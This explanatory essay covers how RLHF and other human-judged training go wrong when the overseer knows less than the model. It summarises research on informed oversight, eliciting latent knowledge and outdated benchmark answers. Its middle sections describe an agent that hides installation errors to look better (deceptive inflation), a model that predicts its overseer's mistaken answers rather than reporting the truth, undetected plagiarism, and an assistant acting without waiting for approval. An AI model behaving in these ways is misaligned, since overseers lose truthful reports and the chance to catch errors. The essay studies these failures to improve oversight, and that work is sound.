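# When the overseer knows less than the system it oversees

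## How human judgments train a model, and four ways the judge falls behind

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, adopted it because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Similar judgments decide how a model scores on tests and whether its work is used. All of this assumes that the judge can tell good output from bad, which isn't true when the judge lacks a fact or skill that the answer depends on.

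An overseer is any person or system whose judgment trains, grades or approves a model's output. A knowledge gap exists when the model has information relevant to the quality of its output that the overseer lacks. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the highest safe daily dose of a painkiller, and the chatbot gives the right figure. An overseer who remembers an older, higher limit will mark the answer wrong. The model then loses credit for a correct answer, and the record doesn't show that the overseer made the mistake.

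### From a comparison to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes an "objective mismatch" at this stage, because skill at predicting text is different from doing what a user wants. RLHF tries to correct this mismatch in four steps.

1. Developers give the model a prompt and sample two or more responses.
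2. An annotator, a person paid to label or compare model outputs, picks the better response. The record of that choice is a preference label.
3. Developers use many such labels to fit a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score in place of the annotator.
4. Developers train the original model to produce responses that score well. At this stage researchers call it the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability.

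*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes an early and influential case, OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers to give the policy a decent starting point, then ranked between four and nine responses per prompt. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Annotators later preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Pairs of annotators agreed on individual comparisons only 72.6% of the time, even though they had passed a screening test and shared written instructions.

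Fitting the reward model requires a rule that connects choices to scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Here *a* and *b* are two responses to the same prompt, *P(a ≻ b)* is the probability that an annotator prefers *a* to *b*, and *r(a)* and *r(b)* are their scores. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *e* is a constant, about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for *a* gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Developers adjust the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

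The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding ten points to every response's score for a prompt changes nothing, so no score means "correct". Lambert's *Preference Data* points out that the chosen response is often just the best of those shown, and all of them may be wrong. His *Lecture 8* also questions the use of a single number, since people's preferences drift during and after labeling, depend on framing, and can run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A.

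The training step has a formula of its own. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard goal: make the average score as high as possible, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty is there partly because the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was fitted on. The policy that best meets this goal is

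$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_0(y \mid x) \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where *x* is the prompt and *y* a response. The starting policy gives *y* the probability *π₀(y | x)*, and the trained policy gives it *π(y | x)*. The score *r(x, y)* is the same *r* as before with the prompt written out, and exp(*z*) means *e* to the power *z*. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty. *Z(x)* is the sum of *π₀* times exp(*r*/β) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

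If a prompt has two possible responses, with starting probabilities of 20% and 80%, and the rarer one scores one point higher, the optimal policy raises the rarer one's probability to 40% when β is 1, 65% when β is 0.5, and 93% when β is 0.25. Real training only approximates this optimum. Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, aims at the same optimum but trains the policy on the labels without a separate reward model.

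Neither formula has a term for whether a response is true. Truth can affect training only through *r*, which comes from the annotators' choices. If annotators regularly prefer the wrong painkiller dose, training multiplies the wrong dose's probability just as it would have multiplied the right one's.

### Judgment outside the preference label

Much recent training uses no preference labels but still depends on human judgment. In mathematics, developers often grade against an answer key. As *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes, a program compares the model's final answer with the one in the key, by matching text or by symbolic algebra. The comparison is mechanical, but somebody decided on a particular date what went into the key. The method also passes faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

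Essays and advice have no final answer to match, so developers write a grading rubric, a list of criteria for scoring responses. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes the check in such domains as an approximate judgment of quality. Using it to select outputs raises their expected quality but doesn't guarantee the quality of any one of them. Someone also has to write the standard, which is harder than applying it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) finds that when language models write sets of acceptable answers, most of the errors are omissions. Reviewers tend to miss these because there is no entry to look at.

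With an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's output, people contribute earlier in the process. In constitutional AI, people choose a set of principles and a language model applies them to responses. Researchers usually measure an AI judge's accuracy by its agreement with human labels, so the annotators' mistakes count as correct answers.

Finally, people approve finished work. A chatbot user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, or picks one of two replies shown side by side. An engineer accepts a piece of code. Lambert notes that some companies train future models on such clicks and others use them only to compare models.

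### Four ways the judge falls behind

A judge's knowledge can become outdated as the world changes. A museum guide who learned the opening hours last spring may wrongly correct a visitor who has just read the new ones on the door. An answer key that names a head of government who has since left office is also wrong now, though it used to be correct.

Labels can also go stale because the model changes. A driving instructor's notes from a pupil's first lesson warn about stalling at junctions. A year later the pupil never stalls but takes corners too fast, so the notes, though accurate, are useless for grading today's drive. Labels on an early model's outputs have the same problem, which is why Lambert stresses collecting them on outputs from the current family of models. Chaudhari and colleagues explain that, with limited feedback, a reward model assigns inaccurate scores to inputs it has not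 seen. A stale label is therefore either a judgment that was right when made and is wrong now, as with the guide, or one made on outputs unlike those the model now produces, as with the instructor.

Annotator drift is a systematic change over time in an annotator's accuracy or standards. For example, a teacher who marks eighty essays in an evening may hold the last ten to a different standard from the first ten, even though their quality is the same. Drift can also be an improvement, since people get better with practice.

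The model improves until the annotator can no longer judge its work. Similarly, a parent can easily check a child's arithmetic homework but some years later cannot follow the child's calculus. The child has advanced, while the parent's arithmetic is as good as ever and calculus is no harder than it was.

These causes call for different repairs. The guide needs a newer timetable and the instructor needs fresh notes, but it wouldn't help to have the parent check the calculus again tomorrow. Researchers are working on the parent's problem under the name scalable oversight, which covers methods meant to let a weaker overseer reliably supervise a more capable model. In practice, it is hard to identify the cause from the labels alone. When an annotator and a model disagree about a drug dose, the disagreement looks the same whether the guideline changed last month, the annotator is tired, or the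 question was always beyond the annotator.

### Why judging is easier than producing, and when it stops being easier

Checking an answer often takes much less skill than finding it, so the parent's position is not hopeless. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of a Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. RLHF depends on this difference, and some plans for supervising stronger models depend on it even more. *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* lists "evaluation is easier than generation" among its reasons for hope and calls it a very general principle.

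The difference comes mainly from search. Anyone who can check answers can in principle produce them too, by proposing candidates and testing each until one passes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* therefore attributes the gap to the amount of computation the search takes. Whether one can always avoid that much computation is the P versus NP question in computer science, which is still open. In related work, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a language model can learn to score correct responses above incorrect ones while remaining very unlikely to produce a correct one. Its example is the Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start.

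Facts work differently, because there is little to search through. A person either has some trace of a fact in memory or does not. The advantage here is that recognition is easier than recall, so someone who cannot remember a name can still pick it from a list. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) measured this advantage in language models in *The Future of Facts*. They invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on sentences that stated them. The models consistently learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. The advantage existed only at intermediate levels of exposure, because the models could do neither with too little exposure and most could do both with enough.

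Commercial models showed the same pattern on real facts. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 got about half right. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. On winning lottery numbers, which few people write about, the models never did both well. These measurements are of models, and we can only guess how closely human annotators follow the same curve. But the lower end is almost certainly the same for humans, because someone who has never encountered a fact can't recognize it.

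Davidson and colleagues also replaced some invented facts with new versions and continued training. When asked for the fact, the models gave the new answer, but when asked to check an answer, they confirmed both the new one and the old one. An AI judge with this problem would accept an outdated answer as well as the correct one, even though it would give the correct one if asked directly.

Checking can also be harder than producing. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that producing an answer gets easier as the number of correct answers grows, since any one will do, while a checker must still rule on borderline cases. In security, for example, a programmer can keep to constructions she knows are safe, but a reviewer of someone else's code has to consider every input an attacker might try. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike concedes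 such exceptions, including that signing your name is easier than deciding whether a scribble is your signature. He claims that checking is still easier than producing in academic research.

The same 2025 paper proves that picking the correct answer from a set of options is strictly easier than verifying a single answer. Giving a preference label is close to picking, so preference labels are cheap to collect, and an annotator can choose sensibly between two responses without being able to say whether either is right.

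The most direct evidence on the parent's problem comes from Pandit and colleagues. They had three leading models of 2025 write step-by-step solutions to 80 recent problems from mathematics olympiads and similar contests, and paid mathematicians for more than 500 hours of grading. The mathematicians graded 1,860 steps and found 58% of them correct. Pandit and colleagues then had 29 models grade the same steps. The weak judges accepted nearly every step, including the wrong ones. One measure averages the share of correct steps a judge accepts and the share of incorrect steps it rejects, so guessing earns 50%. GPT-5 scored 87% on this measure, and the older GPT-4.1 scored only 56%. Models that were better at solving hard problems generally ranked higher as judges, which suggests that checking requires some solving skill. This is a correlation across models, so it doesn't show how much skill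 is enough.

The study also has a more hopeful result. When the three models graded their own solutions, they graded a larger share of steps correctly than they had solved correctly on nearly all problems. Pandit and colleagues infer that a judge may not need to be as strong as the model it checks. Part of that grading accuracy requires no checking, however. A judge who approves everything is right about every correct step, so its accuracy equals the solver's success rate, which was 58% over the whole collection. This is the deference baseline, the accuracy an overseer gets by accepting the model's answer. Only accuracy above this baseline counts as checking, and the baseline rises as models improve.

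### What a label is for

Whether a knowledge gap does damage depends on what the designers wanted from the annotator. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. As extensions of the designers, annotators apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge. As sources of evidence, they supply independent information about facts or about what a community believes. As authorities, they have standing to decide because they represent the wider public.

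Coyne assigns questions of style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, mainly to extension. An annotator may misread what the designers want, but the designers can overrule the label, and their taste isn't mistaken just because the model knows more than they do. Coyne assigns to authority the question of whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. There is a fact about who won, but the decision to answer or refuse raises questions of democratic legitimacy, and knowing more election law than the annotators doesn't give a model the standing to settle them.

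Coyne's example of evidence about facts is whether a model has a medication dosage right. The label is useful only to the extent that it reflects the correct dose, and an annotator's other qualities can't make up for outdated or insufficient knowledge. Coyne advises choosing annotators for their expertise, because the designers know no more about dosage than the annotators do. This comparison leaves out the model. Recruiting better annotators helps less once the model's answers are more reliable than those of the available experts.

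The usual safeguards weaken as well. Coyne considers agreement between annotators a suitable check for factual labels, and thinks Condorcet's jury theorem can justify majority voting. Both depend on annotators being right more often than not. If five people judge independently, the majority is right 68% of the time when each person is right 60% of the time, but only 32% of the time when each is right 40% of the time. Annotators who all learned the same outdated guideline will agree almost perfectly, even where the guideline is wrong.

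The roles also overlap in practice. Coyne classifies InstructGPT under extension because OpenAI's researchers chose annotators partly for agreeing with them. But the researchers also told annotators to look for responses that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and truthfulness is a factual standard. Selecting annotators who agree with the researchers about what is true favors those who share the researchers' mistakes. Coyne recommends labeling each quality separately, with annotators selected separately for each. With a single preference label, an annotator may prefer one of two answers about painkillers only because it is friendlier, and training on that label will still raise the reward model's score for the dose in that answer.

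## What a model learns from an evaluator who is wrong

A wrong label does little damage when other annotators make different mistakes, and a great deal when they all make the same one.

### Random error and shared error

Suppose one answer to the painkiller question gives the current limit, which is correct, and another gives an older, higher limit. If annotators who pay attention prefer the correct answer 90% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives it a lead of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 points. If a random fifth of the labels are then reversed, to represent misclicks and hurried reading, the correct answer wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of comparisons, and its lead shrinks to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05 points. It would stay ahead at any reversal rate below one half. More labels help here because they make the order of the two answers more certain.

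Suppose instead that 70% of annotators learned the older limit and never heard that it changed, and that everyone picks the answer matching their belief. The correct answer wins only 30% of comparisons, so its reward is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 points lower than the outdated answer's. Collecting more labels from the same people would make the estimate of this gap more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

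Training on the labels then amplifies the error. By the formula for the optimal policy, training multiplies the odds of one answer against another by exp(*d*/β), where *d* is the difference between their scores. If the model gave the right dose 90% of the time before training, its odds of doing so were 9 to 1. With β = 0.1, the new odds are 9 × exp(−8.47), or about 0.0019 to 1, so the trained model gives the right dose about 0.2% of the time.

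The same calculation for other mixes of annotators, always starting from a policy that is right 90% of the time, gives:

| Annotators who believe the current limit | Lead of the true answer | True answer after training, β = 1 | True answer after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | +0.85 | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 55% | +0.20 | 92% | 99% |
| 45% | −0.20 | 88% | 55% |
| 30% | −0.85 | 79% | 0.2% |

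At β = 0.1, a ten-point shift in the annotators' beliefs takes the policy from nearly always right to right about half the time. A stronger penalty preserves more of the original model's correct answers, but also more of the mistakes that annotators could correct. These figures assume that the reward model scores the pair exactly as the labels imply. A real reward model also generalizes from other prompts, which may reduce the error or spread it to other drugs.

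Much of the theory of RLHF allows only for random error. It treats annotators as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the true values as scores. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) cites earlier work showing that, under this assumption, unlimited comparisons determine the value of every outcome up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy. The guarantee fails when annotators base their choices on false beliefs about what happened.

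### What the overseer would have to know

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, posed the general problem, which he called informed oversight. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) gives a formal version. An agent A produces an action *y*, and an overseer B gives it a reward *B(y)*, which is B's estimate of the action's real value *U(y)*. Training pushes A toward actions with a high *B(y)*. This amounts to pursuing *U(y)* only if the estimate is "efficient" relative to A, meaning that A cannot predict where it is wrong. If A can predict the errors, it gets the most reward by choosing actions that B overrates. So B needs to know whatever A knows that bears on the action's value.

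Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* restates Christiano's example of plagiarism. An agent has to write an original critical analysis, with a library as its source material. The overseer has time to look at only a small fraction of the books. If the agent copies its analysis from a book the overseer hasn't looked at, the text reads as well as an original one and earns the same reward.

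A more intelligent overseer may do no better, because she still lacks the particular book. jessicat assumes that the overseer is smarter than the agent and finds that oversight can still fail, since the agent "may think thoughts B [the overseer] does not" while choosing its action. One example uses a one-way function, such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a string that nobody can feasibly turn back. Suppose the overseer wants strings made from inputs that begin with 111. The agent knows whether its string qualifies because it chose the input, but the overseer sees only the string and has no good way to set the reward.

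In this case the agent can hand over the input, and the overseer can run the function to check it. But if she wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden message, the agent can prove that a picture is bad by pointing out a message, but has no short way to prove that a picture is clean. A comment on Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a copy of jessicat's page, draws this distinction and asks how to get the agent to supply the arguments against its own work. Similarly, the agent can prove that a text is plagiarized by pointing to the book it copies, but no single book can prove that a text is original.

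Saunders proposes random checks with very large penalties. Say the library holds 10,000 books, the agent copied from one of them, and the overseer compares the text with ten books picked at random. She has one chance in a thousand of catching the copy. If an undetected copy earns 1 point, then with any penalty above 999 points, copying loses points on average. Saunders takes the principle from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that punishment must grow as it becomes less certain.

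Saunders works through the scheme's side effects. An agent that hasn't read the whole library may accidentally write something that resembles a book it never saw. To lower that risk, it will write about an obscure blog post rather than Shakespeare, whom thousands of books discuss, even if the essay on Shakespeare would be more valuable. It also gains by choosing actions that would be hard to detect if they turned out to be forbidden. The scheme also requires a check that exposes the problem at least some of the time. Rereading the answer is not enough if the overseer trusts the older painkiller limit, because they can approve it every time.

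The overseer could also look at how the agent arrived at its action. jessicat notes that the overseer would then have to understand something about the agent's internal workings, and would prefer a solution that assumes less.

### Reporting the truth or predicting the overseer's answer

Another idea is to ask the model what it knows. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains why this is difficult. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses internally but doesn't put into its output.

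In the report's main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while the diamond's owner watches through a camera. A thief might steal the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture looks the same. Suppose the AI's internal calculations distinguish this theft from an ordinary night. The owner wants to train the system to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" on past cases where she is sure of the answer.

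The system can earn full marks on those cases either by translating its own information into an honest answer or by predicting what the owner would conclude from the footage. The two strategies give different answers only when the footage fools her, and she has no correct labels for such cases, so more labels of the kind she can give don't separate the strategies.

Errors in the labels favor a system that predicts the overseer's answers over one that answers honestly. If the owner labels 1,000 cases and mislabels 50 of them, a perfectly honest system matches 950 of her labels, while a system that predicts her answers matches all 1,000. Training rewards agreement with the overseer, and a model can agree with her fully only by reproducing her mistakes. This is the same shared error as in the dosage example.

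Lang and colleagues describe the problem as unsolved and point out that a solution has to translate the model's concepts into human ones. One optional part of ARC's research plan is a tool for determining whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons".

### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

An AI agent that works on a computer may run hundreds of commands, while the user sees only a short log of them. Lang and colleagues study RLHF in this setting with a mathematical model in which the agent sees everything and the evaluator sees only some observations. From these she forms a belief, which assigns a probability to each sequence of events that might have produced them. She compares two pieces of work by their expected value under that belief. The developers then run ordinary RLHF as if she had seen everything.

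With unlimited comparisons, training finds the policy whose work looks best to her. Its apparent value is connected to its true value by

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \overline{E}^{+}(\pi) - \overline{E}^{-}(\pi)$$

where *J(π)* is the average true value of the policy's work and *J*<sub>obs</sub>*(π)* the average value that the evaluator expects. *Ē*⁺ is the average amount by which she overestimates the work, counting zero whenever she does not, and *Ē*⁻ is the same for underestimates.

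Lang and colleagues define two failures relative to a truly optimal policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if the evaluator overestimates it more than the optimal policy and it looks better to her. It shows overjustification if she underestimates it less than the optimal policy but its true value is lower, because it puts too much effort into making a good impression. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who uses the whole weekly meeting to go through last week's work in detail. The advisor ends up better informed, but the two have no time left to plan the next steps.

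The main theorem compares a policy that looks best to the evaluator but isn't truly optimal with a truly optimal policy that doesn't look best to her. Relative to the second, the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. It has a higher *J*<sub>obs</sub> and a lower *J*, so by the formula its *Ē*⁺ minus *Ē*⁻ must be larger. That can happen only if overestimation is higher or underestimation is lower.

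Their small example is an agent that installs a graphics driver and then, if it chooses, a software package called CUDA. The driver is worth 1 point, a working CUDA installation 10 more, and a failed one costs 5. The agent can add a few characters to its command that discard any error message. A failure that the agent hides costs 6, since the user dislikes the concealment as well. When the log shows the driver and nothing about CUDA, the user cannot tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure. The outcome depends on how likely CUDA is to install and on how strongly she suspects a hidden failure when the log is silent. Their formulas give these values:

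| What the agent does after the driver | True value, 50% chance of success | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | True value, 10% chance of success | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With an even chance of success, the best policy is to make the attempt and leave any errors visible. But hiding errors looks better to the user, so RLHF selects for it, a failure called deceptive inflation. RLHF stops favoring hiding once the user's suspicion exceeds five in six, and in simulations the trained agent switched exactly where the theory predicted. A very suspicious user causes a different failure, called overjustification. With a 10% chance of success, the agent should stop after installing the driver, but the user takes the lack of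 further output in the log as a sign of a hidden failure. The agent therefore makes an attempt that will probably fail, so that it has something to show.

An agent can meet the definition of deceptive inflation without intending anything, as long as training selects what looks good. The theorem assumes that each situation always produces the same observation and that the evaluator's choices follow her expected values with only random noise. It describes the end point of training with unlimited data, not the size of the failures in practice. In some experiments, though, training showed the same pattern, raising people's approval of answers without making the answers more correct. Lang and colleagues consider their model of the evaluator optimistic and expect practical problems to be at least as bad. They also note that apparent and true value would coincide if the evaluator knew exactly which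 policy she was judging and reasoned perfectly, because she would then know how often the agent hides errors.

### Correcting for a mistaken belief

If developers knew what an evaluator believed, they could reinterpret her feedback. In an early experiment, people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of it. If the developers knew that an evaluator thought she saw a grasp, they could infer from her approval that she values grasping. They could then reward the hand only for real grasps, and not for appearing to grasp the ball.

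Lang and colleagues tried this in simulation on the CUDA task and a similar one, giving the learning system the evaluator's exact beliefs. In three of four cases, it found the best policy where ordinary RLHF did not, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth case, the agent kept hiding errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the learner can infer only the average value of hiding and not hiding errors from the feedback. It can assign any value to hiding as long as the average is right. Lang and colleagues call this freedom the ambiguity. They prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values.

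Nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of events, however. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore assume that people judge work by a limited set of features, such as whether code is valid or has a security hole. The true value of a piece of work and the score that an evaluator gives it are then

$$\text{value} = \sum_i \lambda_i R_i, \qquad \text{score} = \sum_i \epsilon_i R_i$$

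where *λᵢ* is how strongly feature *i* is actually present, *εᵢ* is how strongly the evaluator believes it to be present, and *Rᵢ* is how much she likes it. The developers know *λ*, *ε* and the scores, and want to find *R*.

Suppose an evaluator scores four blocks of code. One has a security hole that she misses, and she notices no holes in the others. Her scores then contain no information about how much she dislikes security holes, and a learner could conclude that she likes them. Now add a fifth block that is identical to the one with the missed hole, except that she notices the hole this time. If she gives the fifth block −3 and the block with the missed hole 2, noticing a hole must lower her score by 5. The developers can then correct the 2 to −3, even though she still doesn't know that block has a hole.

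Lang and Forré prove a general condition under which this works. The ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible piece of work, written as a list of numbers, are a weighted sum of the feature lists the evaluator believed she saw. Roughly, every feature that matters has to appear in her beliefs in enough different combinations to separate its effect from the others. A feature she never notices stays ambiguous unless the developers already know something about her values that settles it.

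Knowing the evaluator's features and beliefs exactly is a demanding requirement, and "belief model covering" relaxes it. One belief model covers another if, for any values the other model allows, it can reproduce both the true value of all possible work and the evaluator's scores. Developers can then do without her actual list of features, as long as their model is rich enough to imitate it. If that richer model leaves no ambiguity, any values in it that reproduce her scores also give the right value for everything else. But a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the one it covers, so developers may need more varied feedback to remove it.

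To apply this in practice, Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from the internal activity of a capable AI model. Other researchers have found that simple linear formulas can often identify human concepts in such activity. The developers would also need a version of the model that misses what the evaluator misses, which they might get by prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of the proposal, since a model can imitate a person's answers while its internal activity still reflects what it knows. The paper is theoretical and does not test the idea. It also assumes that evaluators give exact scores and that value is a simple weighted sum. The correction works only if something in the system detects the security hole that the evaluator missed, so it helps most where the model's knowledge is good and the developers can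 already read it.

### Beliefs about what the agent can do

An evaluator may see everything an agent did and still misjudge what it will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly. If an annotator prefers that road because she believes the car will drive perfectly, and the trained car doesn't, her label may lead it to drive off the cliff. An annotator who underestimates a car that drives well teaches it to waste time on the inland road.

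Common models of preference assume that annotators judge either what happened in the clip they saw or how good each action would be if the agent behaved perfectly afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues propose that people instead judge each action by how well they expect the agent to carry on from there. In a study with human participants, changing what people believed about an agent's abilities led to a statistically significant change in their preferences.

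They also ask what an annotator ought to believe. For a fixed set of comparisons, the ideal belief is one that leads to the best policy that any labeling of those comparisons could produce. Assuming a perfect agent is ideal if the annotators can supply unlimited error-free labels and the model can represent any policy. Otherwise it may not be, and in their simulations it often led to worse policies. They prove a limit on the damage in a simple case:

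$$J_{\text{actual}} \ge J_{\text{ideal}} - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

Here *J*<sub>ideal</sub> is the average value of the policy trained on ideal labels, and *J*<sub>actual</sub> is the average value of the policy trained on the annotator's labels. The annotator's estimate of the value of one action in one situation is off by *δ*. The weight on each later step relative to the one before is *γ*, which is between 0 and 1. If *γ* is 0.9, an error of 1 point can lower the average value by up to 10 points, because the agent may repeat the bad choice many times. The proof assumes one-step comparisons, annotators who never choose against their beliefs, a policy that stores a separate choice for every situation, and training that fits every label. Large language models don't meet these conditions, so the exact bound doesn't apply to them.

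The ideal belief may require knowledge that nobody has, since it depends on how training will turn out. Still, the study suggests an easy partial fix, which is to tell annotators what the model can and cannot do before they start labeling.

### Whether a better-informed AI should wait for approval

Human judgment also serves as a check when a person can stop an AI system before it acts. In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled this as the off-switch game, in which an AI assistant can act, switch itself off, or wait while a human decides whether it may act. They showed that if the human is rational and fully informed, an assistant that is trying to give her what she wants, but is unsure what that is, always has reason to wait. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop the assumption that she is fully informed.

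In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0 with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that suits either the legacy version or the modern one, also with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

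Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always waits, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running unknown code is worth −1 on average, and to approve on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, for an overall average of 1 point. The two do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which the user refuses on version 1.0 and approves on 2.0. The four equally likely cases are then worth 3, −1, 0 and 5, an average of 1.75. The best arrangement therefore has the assistant sometimes act without asking, even though both are rational and share the same goal.

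Garber and colleagues also prove that the assistant can always wait for the human's decision without loss if it knows nothing useful that she doesn't, and that the assistant never needs to wait if she knows nothing useful that it doesn't, because her decision can't be better than the assistant's.

The proofs assume that the assistant's goals are exactly the human's, that asking has no downside, that both sides know the rules and probabilities of the game, and that they coordinate on the best joint plan. The assumption about goals is the hardest to satisfy. A policy trained by the annotators who believed the older painkiller limit has learned to value the wrong answer, and letting it act without approval would remove a chance to catch the error. So the theorem gives no reason to trust a model just because it is better informed.

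Narrowing the knowledge gap can make an assistant less willing to wait. Garber and colleagues construct games in which the best-performing assistant waits less often when the human has more information or when the two can exchange a limited message. The extra information never lowers the best result they can achieve together, but it can allow new plans in which the assistant acts alone in more situations. If the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, however, the human can make every decision herself without worsening the result.

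## Facts that changed after the answer was written

SelfAware, a set of test questions for language models released in 2023, includes the question "What is the most populated country in the world?" and stores China as the answer. India now has more people, so a model that correctly answers India loses the point. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses this item to introduce a general problem. A grader that only compares the response with an undated stored answer can't distinguish a mistake from a change in the world. A model trained on older text answers China and gets the point. If developers use the same stored answer to reward a model during training, the model learns to answer China.

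Human annotators who rely on memory can make this mistake, like the ones who never heard that the painkiller limit had changed. Nobody seems to have directly measured how often they mark true new facts as false, so the evidence comes from answer keys and AI judges. *CriticEval* (2024), which tests how well language models critique answers, strongly urged its annotators to search the internet to check facts. The reason it gave was that GPT-4 tends to invent facts, but a search can also correct an annotator's outdated belief.

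### How much of an answer key goes out of date

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare models. Jiang and colleagues examined five popular benchmarks that test factual accuracy. They looked only at time-sensitive questions, which have a checkable answer that can change. They used Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, to identify these by majority vote over three attempts. On 150 questions that people had also labeled, the model found every time-sensitive question and was right on 90% overall, so the selection included some stable questions.

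On July 18 and 19, 2025, the researchers looked up the current answers. Their system searched Wikipedia first, which settled only 22% of the questions. It split each remaining question into smaller ones and searched Google up to 15 times, stopping when a model judged the evidence sufficient. Reviewers checked 105 of the retrieved answers and found 89.52% accurate, with moderate agreement between reviewers. Eight models released between July 2023 and September 2024 then answered the same questions.

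Write *y* for the stored answer, *y\** for the current one and *ŷ* for the model's response, and let Pr mean the share of time-sensitive items. The three metrics are then

$$\text{drift score} = \Pr(y \neq y^*)$$

$$\text{misleading rate} = \Pr(\hat{y} = y^* \text{ and } \hat{y} \neq y)$$

$$\text{alignment gap} = \Pr(\hat{y} = y^*) - \Pr(\hat{y} = y)$$

The drift score measures only the benchmark. The misleading rate is the share of items on which a model loses credit for a current answer. The alignment gap is the misleading rate minus the share of items on which the model gains credit for an outdated answer.

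The misleading rate ranged from 8% to 24%, and GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate on four of the five benchmarks. The last column of this table converts its rate into a share of the whole benchmark:

| Benchmark | Released | Time-sensitive share | Published drift score | GPT-4o-mini penalized, time-sensitive items | GPT-4o-mini penalized, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37% | 20% | 0.4% |
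| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 64% | 17% | 2.4% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24% | 24% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 37% | 23% | 4.5% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28% | 22% | 2.5% |

The highest and lowest published drift scores, 64% for BoolQ and 24% for Natural Questions, can't be right. Both match, to two decimal places, figures that the paper gives elsewhere for Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy, and both conflict with GPT-4o-mini's results. On 61% of BoolQ items, GPT-4o-mini's response matched both the stored and the current answer, so at most 39% of the items can be outdated. On 35% of Natural Questions items, its response matched exactly one of the two answers, so at least 35% must have changed. The other three scores fit the rest of the data to within about a point. A fair reading is that roughly three or four in ten time-sensitive answers were outdated, with no clear tendency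 for older benchmarks to have more outdated answers.

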